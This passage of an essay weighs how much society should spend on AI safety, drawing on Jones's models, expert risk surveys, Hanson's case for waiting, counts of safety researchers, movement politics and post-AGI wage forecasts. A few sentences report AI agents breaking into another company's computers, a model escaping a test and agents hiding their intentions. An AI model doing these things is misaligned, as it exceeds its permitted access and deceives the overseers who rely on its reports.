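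Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that the middle half of the answers ran from 1% to 25%. Suppose all of that risk fell within ten years and meant death. If the calculation counts every year's spending as a cost and keeps the other baseline values, a researcher who puts the risk at 1% should want society to spend nothing, one who puts it at 10% should want it to spend 15.8% of output, and one who puts it at 25% should want about a quarter.

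That calculation probably overstates the risk that most of them see in the next decade. The question set no deadline, and permanent disempowerment could leave people alive. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the survey randomly assigns three versions of the question, one of which asks about the next hundred years. All three had medians of 5% or 10% in 2023, so the result does not depend on a single phrasing, but a hundred years is still ten times Jones's period.

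The people who answered may also differ from the 90% who did not. Portfolio adds that the survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less in the venues AI Impacts used. Knowing how to build AI systems is also different from knowing how to forecast an event with no precedent. Another study surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, and only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. The two results are compatible, since somebody can put the probability of extinction at 10% and still worry more about false information this year.

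Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on aligning AI with human values, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). His estimate covers the right period, and he knows frontier systems better than most of the people surveyed, but people who think the danger is large are also more likely to take a job like his.

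The lowest recent estimates come from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, for which the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of AI experts in May and June 2026. The experts estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity within five years of its start. If AI progress is slow, meaning that AI remains a capable assistant, the median estimate was 0.08% by 2030 and 1% by 2050. If AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median estimates rise to 1% and 5%.

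A 5% chance of an event that kills a tenth of humanity gives each person a 0.5% chance of dying in it, compared with nearly 5% if the event kills almost everyone. Under the corrected rule, the baseline threshold for spending anything is between 2% and 3%. The forecasts for slow progress fall below it, and those for rapid progress fall above or below it depending on the time horizon and how many people die.

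Jones needs to know what the risk would be if nobody spent anything on reducing it, but all of these forecasts take into account whatever precautions the forecaster expects. A commenter on Hanania's article points out that some optimistic forecasts may assume that governments will restrict the technology. If a forecaster puts the risk at 1% because she expects a large safety effort to succeed, her forecast is a reason to make that effort.

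### How well the money works

Nobody has measured ξ. Jones sets it at 0.5 in the baseline and varies it from 0 to 0.99 in the simulations.

The shape of his curve matters as much as the number. With ξ at 0.5 and a 1% risk, the first $1 billion lowers the risk by about 1 in 8 million, which saves about 40 lives on average, at $25 million each. The hundredth billion does almost exactly as much as the first, because the curve hardly bends until society has spent trillions.

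Real research probably doesn't work like this, because the first billion dollars can pay for the most promising projects and later billions have to pay for worse ones. If the first billion removed a thousandth of a 1% risk, it would save 3,400 lives on average, worth $34 billion. A government could then be right to spend several billion dollars but not several trillion. Jones's curve rules this out, because it implies that if the trillionth dollar isn't worth spending, the first billion isn't either.

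There is also a limit to how quickly a society can spend money well on AI safety. If the government divided 1% of American output among the roughly 1,100 people estimated to work in the field, each would have about $260 million a year. Much of the money would have to go to things other than salaries, such as computing power for safety experiments, outside audits and better security. Building new laboratories and training people to run them also takes time.

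The model has no such delay, so society can spend the full share from the first year. This is why the best yearly share in Jones's table rises slightly, from 15.8% to 16.9%, when the danger is five years away instead of ten. If spending has to start small, a shorter deadline could lower the best share, because much of the money would arrive too late to be useful.

### Going slower

A society can also reduce the risk through safety rules, which can be costly even if the government's budget does not change. If AI would raise American output by 2% next year and a rule delayed this by six months, the delay would cost 1% of a year's output, about $290 billion. Such a rule needs no new laboratories, so the limits on hiring matter less.

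But unlike research, delay makes people wait for AI's benefits. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023; journal version 2024) examines how much risk those benefits would justify. In its simplest version, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, and each year of using it carries a 1% risk of extinction. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. The expected loss from another year of AI is therefore 1% × 6, or 6% of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so society should keep using it.

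As people get richer, though, a year of life becomes worth more to them. They should stop once a year of life is worth ten times their consumption, because the loss then equals the gain. When that happens depends on how much people enjoy extra wealth.

With log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. People should then use AI for 40 years, until they are 55 times richer, and accept about a 1 in 3 chance of extinction. If the benefit of extra wealth falls faster (a risk aversion of 2), they should stop after 4.5 years, with consumption up by 57% and a total extinction risk of 4%. At a risk aversion of 3, the total risk is 2%. If AI carries a 2% risk per year instead of 1%, the expected loss each year (12%) exceeds the gain (10%), so nobody should start using it, even with log utility.

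Jones also considers a single decision, in which society either develops AI and faces the risk once or never develops it. The acceptable risk is again 33% with log utility, but it falls to 2% or less at a risk aversion of 2 or 3. At those levels, more consumption, such as a fourth television, adds little to an already comfortable life, so people will accept only a small risk of death to get it.

This result changes if AI also halves mortality rates through better medicine. Even people with a risk aversion of 3 should then accept a risk of about 25%. It makes little difference to a selfish person whether cancer or AI kills her, so she may reasonably take a large risk from AI to escape a larger one from disease.

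The same reasoning applies to delaying AI. About 3 million Americans die each year. If AI would halve that number as soon as it arrived, a six-month pause would result in 750,000 more deaths, or 0.22% of the population. Counting lives alone, the pause is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.22 percentage points. The required reduction is smaller if one counts years of life, because most of the people who die in any year are old. It is also smaller if the medical benefits would take a decade to appear with or without a pause, or if the pause applies only to the most dangerous systems and medical research continues.

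*‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs* adds pauses to Jones's 2023 model. In its example, AI brings 30% growth and a 1% yearly risk, and a six-month pause lowers that yearly risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause raises welfare only if people still value extra wealth highly when they are rich, and either they discount the future very little or the pause achieves the larger reduction. The best case raises the value of the future by 3.27%, while some others lower it by around 0.4%. The post advises great caution about taking these numbers seriously. The model also leaves out AI's medical benefits, which would weaken the case for a pause.

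Jones's first paper, which can justify a large risk, is about whether to develop AI at all. The second, which can justify a large budget, takes AI's development as given and is about how much to spend on making it safer. These conclusions are compatible, because someone who accepts a 25% risk for the sake of longer life should still pay to bring it down to 20%. The benefits and the danger may also come together. Jones notes that AI that transforms living standards is the kind most likely to threaten everyone, so a person who expects AI to cure cancer has less reason to expect a small risk.

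Experts disagree about how fast AI should develop. Portfolio reports that in the AI Impacts survey, 34% of researchers said they would be most optimistic if AI developed faster over the next five years, 34% preferred slower development and 29% the current speed. Yet 72% wanted more safety research, so many who oppose slowing down would still support a larger budget for it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that most of the national security experts surveyed put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of global AI leadership. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, supported that survey.

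### Current spending

Reliable totals for safety spending are hard to find. Impatient_Longtermist gives a figure of just over $100 million worldwide for 2024, but cites no source. Estimates based on staff numbers are higher. If each of the field's 1,100 specialists costs $250,000 a year, including office and computing costs, the total is about $275 million. If the average is $1 million, because AI companies pay well and experiments need expensive chips, the total is $1.1 billion.

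Neither method separates philanthropic spending from government and company spending. Both also leave out the output that companies give up when they slow down. OpenAI's training pauses and its shelved model may have cost it more in 2026 than all safety charities spent, but outsiders can't tell.

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, mostly in data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). This is about 660 times the highest of the three safety estimates and 2,600 times the middle one. The $100 billion that Jones calls easy to justify would be about a seventh of the $725 billion.

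The ratio shows that the safety budget is small, but we can't use it to work out the right size. Data centres are expensive because they contain a great many chips, while a useful safety experiment may need only a few. The break-even calculation is a better guide. Counting only American lives, an extra $1 billion is worth spending if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least 1 in 3.4 million. That sum would pay 4,000 more specialists $250,000 each for a year, nearly four times as many as the field has now, if that many people could do the work.

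## How many specialists are needed, and when

Hiring 4,000 more specialists would be a waste if there were nothing useful for them to do yet. Robin Hanson made a similar argument in his 2019 interview with AI Impacts. He said that about 100 people, or perhaps even 10, would be enough to think in general terms about what might go wrong with AI systems that nobody has built. He thought that fixing faults in actual systems would eventually take far more effort, but that people could do very little of that work before the systems existed.

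Hanson always wanted some people to specialize in AI safety, because someone has to notice when more work becomes worthwhile, and judging that requires knowing the subject fairly well. He suggested setting up a system to track progress so that these specialists could tell everyone else when to start. He had studied how automated about 800 kinds of American jobs were and found that the pattern had hardly changed in 20 years. A break in that pattern would be one sign that AI was beginning to matter.

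### The case for waiting

Engineers can use the plans for a nuclear plant to work out what would happen if a pipe burst or a support broke, though most of the failures they imagine never happen. Hanson doubted that anyone could do the same with an abstract description of a future AI system. He compared it to asking people in the year 1000 to prepare for nuclear war or social media addiction. They could have trained specialists in these problems for centuries without helping anyone.

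Waiting also leaves more to spend. At a return of 5% a year, $1 million grows to $4.3 million in 30 years and to about $130 million in a century.

Both reasons are much stronger if AI is far away, and Hanson put human-level AI at least a century off. He pointed to earlier waves of excitement in the 1930s, the 1960s and 70s, and the 1990s, when impressive demonstrations also persuaded people that something new had begun. AI researchers often gave dates 40 or 50 years ahead, but he didn't trust those estimates. In one survey, researchers gave roughly twice as long for most people to lose their jobs to machines as for computers to be able to do almost everything. If computers can do everything more cheaply, the two should happen at about the same time. Hanson preferred to ask researchers how far their own specialities had come in 20 years, because they would remember all the problems they had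 failed to solve.

A long average wait for AI doesn't by itself make it safe to do nothing. If the average is 200 years but AI is equally likely to arrive in any year, it has a 0.5% chance of arriving next year and about a 5% chance of arriving within ten years. Hanson agreed that a 0.5% chance next year was high enough to act on. If AI instead requires thousands of small advances that take 200 years in total, give or take 20, the chance that it arrives in the next ten years is practically zero.

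Hanson therefore cared a great deal about what he called lumpiness, or how much progress comes in a few big jumps. He thought the evidence favoured small steps. The most cited papers receive only a small fraction of all citations, equally so in every academic field. The best locomotives also gained speed and efficiency mostly through small changes. If AI develops in the same way, people will see it coming and will see minor failures before major ones, as they saw ordinary car crashes before they designed safer cars.

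Hanson granted one exception. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI since the 2000s, described a scenario in which a single system improves itself so quickly that nobody can influence it once it has started. All useful work would have to come before then, and since nobody could predict the date, people would have to start at once. Hanson accepted the reasoning but thought the scenario unlikely. He said he would reconsider if researchers showed that a better basic design could make a system 10 or 100 times more capable, rather than 10% more.

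### Hanson's reasons in 2026

Hanson's interviewers asked him about a different case, in which developers reach human-level AI within about 20 years using existing techniques, so researchers could start useful work on those techniques now. Hanson said he had no objection to such work if the assumption was right. He disagreed only about how likely it was, so his advice to wait depends almost entirely on his forecast.

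The organisation that interviewed him also surveys AI researchers. In 2022 they gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060, and in 2023 the date was 2047. The inconsistency that bothered Hanson remains, because researchers who were asked in 2023 about every occupation instead of every task gave a date of 2116. Someone who trusts that date can still agree with him, since it is about 90 years away. But that forecast had been 2164 a year earlier, so it is a poor basis for a long-term plan.

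The most impressive system Hanson discussed in 2019 was AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go. By 2026 companies were selling agents that write software, and some of OpenAI's had broken into another company's computers. Researchers can run such systems thousands of times and study how they fail. Hanson set no limit on this kind of work. In 2019 he thought it was a good time to deal with hackers and faked videos because those problems already existed.

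Most technical safety researchers now work on existing systems. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists organisations by the kind of work they do. The active ones include about 120 people working on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a trained model), 100 testing what models can do, and about 80 working on the safety of language models. Only eight work on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how an ideal decision-maker would behave, and four more on other theory. A large mixed category may include some abstract work, though the analysis describes it as mostly experimental. The field therefore has roughly as many abstract thinkers as Hanson recommended, and his limit of 100 is not an argument against having more researchers who work on existing systems.

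The history of the field gives Hanson's view some support, however. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the oldest organisation on the list, dates from 2000. According to the list, its research on agent foundations ended in 2024, and it is now classed as an advocacy group. Hanson could fairly call this two decades of early work that ended before the systems it was meant for arrived. A defender of that work could answer that about ten people were too few to solve the problem.

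In 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, Hanson still wanted to save most of the resources for later, or to use them to improve how people control existing organisations. He thought chatbots were especially unlike the systems people feared, which would improve themselves, pursue their own plans and hide their intentions. He also expected the transition to an AI economy to last about ten years, leaving plenty of time for ordinary testing to find problems.

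The agents of 2026 are closer to the feared systems than a chatbot is, and ten years may be shorter than it sounds. At its estimated growth rate of 21% a year, the technical safety field would need more than six years to grow from 600 people to 2,000. If recruitment began only when the transition did, most of the ten years would pass before the field reached that size. Hanson's own rule is to build a field just before using it, which here would mean starting about six years before the specialists are needed.

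Hanson's evidence that progress comes in small steps doesn't show that it will be slow, because small steps can follow one another quickly. The benefit of saving also depends on how long the wait is. Over five years, $1 million grows at 5% to only $1.28 million, and it can't buy experience that nobody acquired in that time. Anyone who still expects human-level AI in the next century can accept his conclusion, but someone who expects it by 2047 should want the field to be growing already.

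### The size of the field

*Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) estimated that 400 people worked in the field, 300 of them technical researchers. Growth from there to the 2025 estimate of 1,100 would be about 40% a year, but part of the increase comes from better counting, because the newer list includes organisations that the older one missed.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* also fits curves to the data and estimates that the number of technical staff grew by 21% a year and non-technical staff by about 30%. These rates may be too low, because the method assumes that every organisation has always had its present number of staff, which makes the early field look too large. For example, it counts Google DeepMind as having 30 safety researchers in 2010, when it was founded. The curve gives about 50 technical researchers for 2015, but a commenter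 who was around at the time remembered at most 30 people working on existential risk from AI.

Several readers thought the total for 2025 was too low. One, a technical safety researcher at a university, commented on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* that it counts only people who work at AI safety organisations. This leaves out a professor who works full-time on safety but calls herself a language-model researcher. It may also leave out Chinese institutes and university programmes in "responsible AI". The list came from web searches and an AI research tool, followed by visits to each organisation's website, so it could easily have missed groups that don't describe themselves as working on safety.

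The list also overcounts in places. It includes 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but someone who works there guessed that only about a quarter of the centre's work concerns the governance of very powerful AI, which would leave about six people.

The suggestion that the count is 50 to 100% too low has weaker support. The estimates for past years rose partly because of the assumption about founding dates, which doesn't affect the count for 2025.

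If both parts of the field kept growing at the fitted rates, the field had nearly 1,400 people by September 2026. A new count could easily be several hundred higher or lower.

The best figure for the other side of the comparison comes from CSET, which estimates that about 519,000 people in the United States were working in AI development in March 2026, fewer than 1% of all workers. The estimate covers people who design, train, adjust, scale up or deploy AI systems, but not those who only use AI in other jobs, whom many earlier estimates included. CSET trained a program to recognise development roles in job advertisements and used a database of employee profiles to estimate the number of workers.

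There are about 470 American AI developers for every safety specialist in the world, or about 300 if the safety field has 1,700 people. Most of those developers probably don't work on the most powerful systems. For example, a company that uses AI to predict demand for garden furniture also needs developers, but it creates very little existential risk. The growth rates may matter more than the current ratio. One reader of the field analysis estimated that work on making AI more capable is growing by 30 to 40% a year. If it grows by 35% a year and technical safety work by 21%, the ratio of capabilities work to safety work will rise by about 70% in five years.

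### Why a small group can do most of the work

Suppose it takes two years of full-time study to become useful at safety research. Over ten years, 1,000 specialists would spend 2,000 person-years learning and 8,000 doing research. If 10,000 people each gave a tenth of their time, they would also put in 10,000 person-years, but each would put in only one year, so none would finish learning. Research that requires long training therefore suits a small number of people who do little else.

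Large groups are also harder to coordinate. A team of 10 has 45 pairs of people who might need to talk to each other, and a team of 100 has 4,950. Later researchers and later funding also tend to go to less promising projects.

Everyone else can support the specialists through taxes. At $250,000 each, 1,000 more would cost $250 million a year, or about 74 cents per American. A software engineer who is good at preparing tax returns does more for safety by paying her 74 cents than by trying to do research in the evenings. This is the best argument for leaving safety to specialists while most people pursue the opportunities in AI. But a government has to collect the money, since few people will volunteer it.

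The argument leaves open how many specialists are enough. In a comment on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, its author compared AI safety with other large projects and concluded that a few thousand talented people can make progress on a major technical problem, as about 3,000 researchers did on the Human Genome Project. The same comment lists 400,000 people for the Apollo programme and one, Isaac Newton, for the law of gravitation. The figures came from ChatGPT, and the examples have little in common with AI safety except that they were difficult.

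A more useful approach is to list the work and count the people it would take. If ten companies each released four powerful models a year, and outsiders needed a team of 25 for two months to test each one, the testing would take 2,000 person-months a year, or 167 people working full-time. If each test took six months, it would take 500 people. METR, Apollo Research and the British government's AI Security Institute, the three organisations that the analysis classifies under evaluations, had about 100 technical staff between them in 2025.

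The number of specialists needed therefore depends on the rules a society chooses as well as on the difficulty of the science. A government that requires six months of testing needs three times as many testers as one that requires two months. People also have to write and enforce the rules, and companies that don't want to wait six months will argue against the rules.

### What specialists cannot supply

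In March 2026 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco office to demand an end to the AI race. Between a few dozen and a couple of hundred came, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Few politicians would lose an election by ignoring them. By then Leading the Future, a network of political funds backed by venture capitalists and AI executives, had reported raising more than $75 million.

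Transformer argues that the safety field can't get what it wants without a much larger base of support. For years its members preferred to speak privately to executives and officials, partly because they feared that publicity would start a race to build the technology. But companies respond to customers, workers and investors, and politicians respond to voters. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that the safety movement would never match the industry's money and influence unless it allied with other groups of voters. He said that Congress will pass laws about AI anyway, and that the groups that take part will shape them.

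Voters do not have to become specialists to help. If a million people each spent two hours a year writing to representatives and attending meetings, they would contribute about 1,000 full-time equivalents, almost as much working time as the whole field had in 2025. They could do this while keeping their jobs and their shares in AI companies. So even if most people should pursue the gains from AI, there can still be a large safety movement, provided those people vote on the subject.

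A small group also lacks many kinds of knowledge. A hospital's night manager would know how the hospital would cope if an AI agent locked its records, but someone who studies the inside of language models may have no idea. In a survey about the AI safety movement's mistakes, 17 prominent safety experts mainly complained that it argued too theoretically and kept too much to itself. Transformer notes that people who already feel the effects of AI, such as graduates who can't find work and women whose faces appear in fake pornography, are among the least represented in the field.

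Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, thinks a popular movement could do more harm than good. He believes the safety community's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's mild support for regulation, and he worries that a badly run campaign would damage both. He also expects the original concern about safety to get neglected. For example, a coalition might win a ban on new data centres in one state, and the companies could build them in the next without changing how they test their models.

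The evidence suggests Leicht's second worry is realistic. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) conclude that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public action, while concern about AI rises when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health. In a 2025 poll cited by Transformer, existential risk ranked last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group. These findings are not fully independent, because the poll came from Seismic and two of the study's researchers work at the Seismic Foundation. If they are right, a mass movement would mostly be about jobs and children. The specialists would have to persuade its members to care about testing and control as well, or accept their help on issues where their interests overlap.

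### Fans and false alarms

Hanson worried more about the enthusiasts around the researchers than about the number of researchers. He told AI Impacts that enthusiasts have been saying for 50 years that it is time to colonise space, and that people have learned to ignore them. If 100,000 fans keep saying that AI is about to cause a disaster, the public may stop listening before the 100 experts have something urgent to report.

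This can happen even if the experts are right. If they correctly put the risk of catastrophe at 1% a year, there is a 95% chance that five years will pass without one. People who heard that a catastrophe would happen, rather than that it could, will probably then conclude that the experts were wrong. Hanson made the same distinction between saying that a pipe could break and saying that it will. A hundred experts can agree to say only that a catastrophe could happen, but they can't control what their fans say.

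Hanson's example of a field without fans is computer security. Its experts give measured warnings that are roughly correct, and nobody accuses them of hysteria. But Hanson admitted that most firms ignore these experts because of more immediate business concerns. Computer security experts have the credibility Leicht wants to protect but lack the political force McCoy thinks is necessary.

So far the public doesn't seem to have stopped listening. Transformer cites an NBC News poll in which voters viewed AI more negatively, on balance, than ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency, but the poll measured feelings about AI in general. Hanson's prediction is about what happens after many years of warnings without a catastrophe, so it is too early to know whether he is right.

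Alarm can also lead to violence. On 10 April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written online about existential risk and had reportedly posted 34 messages in a forum run by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development. PauseAI condemned the attack. Transformer argues that political organising gives angry people a better outlet, and points out that decades of climate campaigning have not produced the violence one might expect. A single attack doesn't show whether a larger movement would make further attacks more or less likely, but it gives campaigners a reason to choose their words carefully.

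### Whether one worry crowds out another

*Big bang, low bar* examines the argument, made in a 2023 *Nature* editorial, that people should stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. If attention is limited, concern about extinction could leave less of it for people whom AI is already harming.

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, gave a more careful version. They responded to a public statement, signed by several heads of AI companies, that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. They believed most signatories thought runaway AI was still some way off and would require a scientific advance that nobody could predict. They argued that unfairness and abuses of power should come first because society can reduce them now. They also suspected that rules against rogue AI would strengthen the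 companies that proposed them. They still wanted to address extreme risks, through institutions that become better prepared for new harms by dealing with existing ones.

A regulator with the power to inspect AI companies could serve both purposes. If it can demand records about a model that gives dangerous medical advice, it can also demand them about a model that escapes from a test. A research budget is harder to share, since studying biased hiring software will do little to explain why an agent hides its intentions.

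Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, doubted in 2021 that worries about AI compete with each other. *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?* responds to the economist Daron Acemoglu, who wanted less concern about superintelligence and more about the effects of existing AI, especially on employment. Alexander observed that people rarely argue like this about other subjects. Nobody says we should worry about police faking evidence instead of police brutality, and concern about one kind of police abuse usually helps those who want to stop the other. When two subjects are unrelated, such as obstruction in Congress and Covid in poor countries, more concern about one hardly affects the other. He saw no reason why present and future risks from AI should be almost the only two worries that compete.

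Alexander's examples are not entirely convincing. People do argue that a dollar spent on health care does more good in Africa than in America, and a legislature that debates one bill all afternoon can't debate another. Nor was he neutral. In the preceding post, *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*, he called the two concerns natural allies but admitted that he often disparages research on the risks of today's narrower systems.

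Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the question in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three experiments on a total of 10,800 people. They ran the first in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to select favorable results afterwards.

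In each experiment, one group read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about AI's immediate harms, a third about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how large their impact would be.

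The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harm. In the first experiment, ratings of AI's ability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points. In every group of the third experiment, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

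One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, and with so many tests a few results will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the P value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. In the third and largest experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction, too small to distinguish from zero. The earlier drop was therefore probably due to chance.

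*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* notes that Hoes described existential risk as "sci-fi doom" when she announced the findings. She evidently did not want to defend people who worry about it, which makes the result a little more credible.

But ratings are a weak test of whether the two kinds of harm compete for attention. A participant can rate both nine out of ten, while a minister with one free hour has to choose between them. Reading five headlines is also very different from seeing years of news coverage. Governments' choices in late 2023, after months of publicity about extinction, were mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI that October dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and jobs as well as the more extreme dangers. At the British government's AI Safety Summit a few days later, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential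 risk.

Competition for money and careers is easier to see, but it takes little from the people Acemoglu had in mind. Alexander pointed out that the money for work on long-term AI risk comes from donors whose main concern is existential risk. If they lost interest in AI, they would probably fund work to prevent nuclear war or pandemics instead, and very little would go to people who had lost their jobs to machines.

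This supports one of Hanson's complaints better than it supports Acemoglu's. Hanson thought far too many of the few people willing to think seriously about the future were focused on AI. He wanted them to divide their effort among possible futures roughly in proportion to how likely each is, with some extra for those with extreme consequences. He proposed a 20-chapter book on different futures, with only one chapter on AI risk. Someone who now thinks AI is among the most likely causes of a catastrophe would give it more than one. But a talented graduate who chooses AI safety might well have worked on the next pandemic instead, and a society that wants thousands more specialists should take that loss into account.

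## Whether getting rich from AI protects a person

The software engineer may have a selfish reason to choose the AI company's shares over the safety job. If AI is about to make her skills worthless, she may want to own part of it before that happens. People in San Francisco who think this way talk about escaping the "permanent underclass", meaning people who could no longer earn a share in AI.

The phrase "permanent underclass" has long circulated on the social network X as both a joke and a warning, according to *Is 500k in SF the permanent underclass?* (2026). In a New York Times essay reprinted by CuencaHighLife, the journalist Jasmine Sun describes the belief that this year is people's last chance to take part in innovation, but she adds that most economists and AI experts don't expect such a future. According to Zershaaneh Qureshi, Sun also found that some people building advanced AI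 do it partly to secure their own place. The idea therefore affects who builds AI, whether or not it is true.

### The last-chance argument

Rudolf Laine, who writes the blog No Set Gauge, published *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* in December 2024. It begins by observing that talent is surprisingly hard to buy. Jeff Bezos had $4.7 billion in 2000, when he started the rocket company Blue Origin. Blue Origin had more money than SpaceX for most of its history, but SpaceX still got far ahead. A rich person who can't judge engineers hires the wrong ones, and the best engineers often care more about the project than the salary. A talented newcomer can therefore beat somebody with far more money.

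AI that could do nearly all paid work would end this advantage. Anyone able to pay for the chips could run a thousand copies of the best AI engineer. An investment fund that now has to find promising founders could instead start hundreds of companies with no human staff. People without capital would have no way to catch up, so everyone would keep roughly the position their starting capital gave them.

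Laine also expects governments to have less reason to help. A modern state gains from educating its people and keeping them prosperous, because they do its work and fight its wars. If AI did both, the state would look after people only out of goodwill. He cites the history book *The Great Leveler*, which concludes that war, revolution, state collapse and pandemics caused all the large reductions in inequality in the past. In his best case, everyone lives well on the income from AI, much as Norwegians do on the income from oil, but nobody without capital can rise.

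The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel explain in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that people who accumulate capital have so far made it less valuable. Capital means everything productive except labour, such as machines, buildings and software, and a worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer. If the rich double the amount of capital and the return on each dollar falls by 60%, their total income from it falls by 20%, while workers earn more because they have better tools. Robots that can use the hammers themselves would remove this check on inequality. If the return fell by only 10% when capital doubled, the owners' income would rise by 80%.

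If nearly all income came from capital, income would be as unequal as ownership of capital is. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. The highest national Gini coefficient on record for income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

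If all capital grew at the same rate, someone with $1 billion would stay 1,000 times as rich as someone with $1 million. The ratio would grow if the richer person saved a larger share of their returns. At a return of 20% a year, a person who reinvests everything has 237 times their original capital after 30 years, while a person who spends half of the return has 17 times.

Trammell and Patel therefore advise anyone who wants a noticeable share of future wealth to accumulate capital as early as possible and to get into private AI companies. They also recommend taking unusually large risks. Most people who do will go bust, but someone who starts far behind has no other way to catch up.

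Trammell and Patel don't predict when any of this will happen. They mention a survey of 2,778 AI researchers whose combined answers gave a 25% chance that machines could do all human work by 2058, and a 50% chance by shortly after 2100. If those dates are right, the engineer probably has her whole career to save. The next few years are her last chance to do so only if full automation comes much sooner than most of those researchers expected.

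### Whether wages would collapse

Workers could receive a tiny share of all income and still be well paid. If AI made the economy 1,000 times larger and the workers' share fell from 60% to 1%, total wages would rise about 17-fold. Trammell and Patel accept that wages might be very high in an automated economy. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, examines their claim that labour's share will fall to zero. Even if it does, that alone doesn't show that the engineer will be poor.

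Matthew Barnett provides one in a newsletter for Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as technology that can replace human workers in every task. He uses a standard formula for output:

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c

L is labour, K is capital, W is land, and A is the level of technology. The exponents a, b and c add up to 1. In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker adds to output, which is

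wage = a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b × W^c

Because a is less than 1, the wage falls as labour, L, rises. AGI that can do everything a worker does in effect adds labour, so L could become enormous.

Suppose a is 0.6 for labour, b is 0.3 for capital and c is 0.1 for land, and AGI multiplies the supply of labour by 100. If nothing else changes, wages fall by 84%. If people and machines also build 100 times as much capital, wages fall by 37%, because the amount of land is fixed. Technology then has to improve by 58% to bring wages back to where they started. If it doubles, wages end up 26% higher than they started.

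The result therefore depends on which grows faster. Barnett thinks AGI could well speed up research enough to raise wages for many years, even after companies have widely adopted it. He doesn't expect this to last, because technology can't improve forever. Growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, the scarcity of land and energy would push wages down.

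In the past, wages could not stay below what a person needed to survive, because workers would starve and the shortage of labour would push wages back up. AGI would remove that floor if it cost less to run than a person costs to feed. Some economists reply that people would still have a comparative advantage, meaning that they would give up relatively little by doing certain kinds of work. Barnett agrees that they could find work, but comparative advantage doesn't determine how much it would pay. If an AI system cost 10 cents an hour and anybody could run as many copies as they liked, no customer would pay the engineer much more than 10 cents an hour for the same work.

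Barnett guesses there is roughly a 1 in 3 chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. These odds don't come from the formula, and the first would be lower for anyone who doubts that AGI will arrive by 2045. He also stresses that he is forecasting wages, not welfare. People could live comfortably on dividends, government payments or charity, so it matters who owns the capital and whether governments share the proceeds.

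Paul Krugman recalls that David Ricardo changed his mind during the Industrial Revolution and concluded that machinery could lower wages even while raising total output. Economists still disagree about whether this happened in Britain at the time, partly because the data are poor.

Nick Maggiulli, an executive at a wealth-management firm, expects new jobs to replace the old ones. In Firstlinks' *There will be no permanent underclass* (2026), he notes that farms employed 90% of American workers in 1790 and employ fewer than 2% now. Nobody in 1790 could have predicted that some workers would become data scientists. But AGI by Barnett's definition could do any new job as soon as someone invented it, which farm machinery could not. The history of farming is a better reason to doubt that AGI is close than to expect good wages once it exists. One of Maggiulli's readers pointed out that a 20-year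 transition could do a lot of harm to the people who live through it.

### Who has made money from AI

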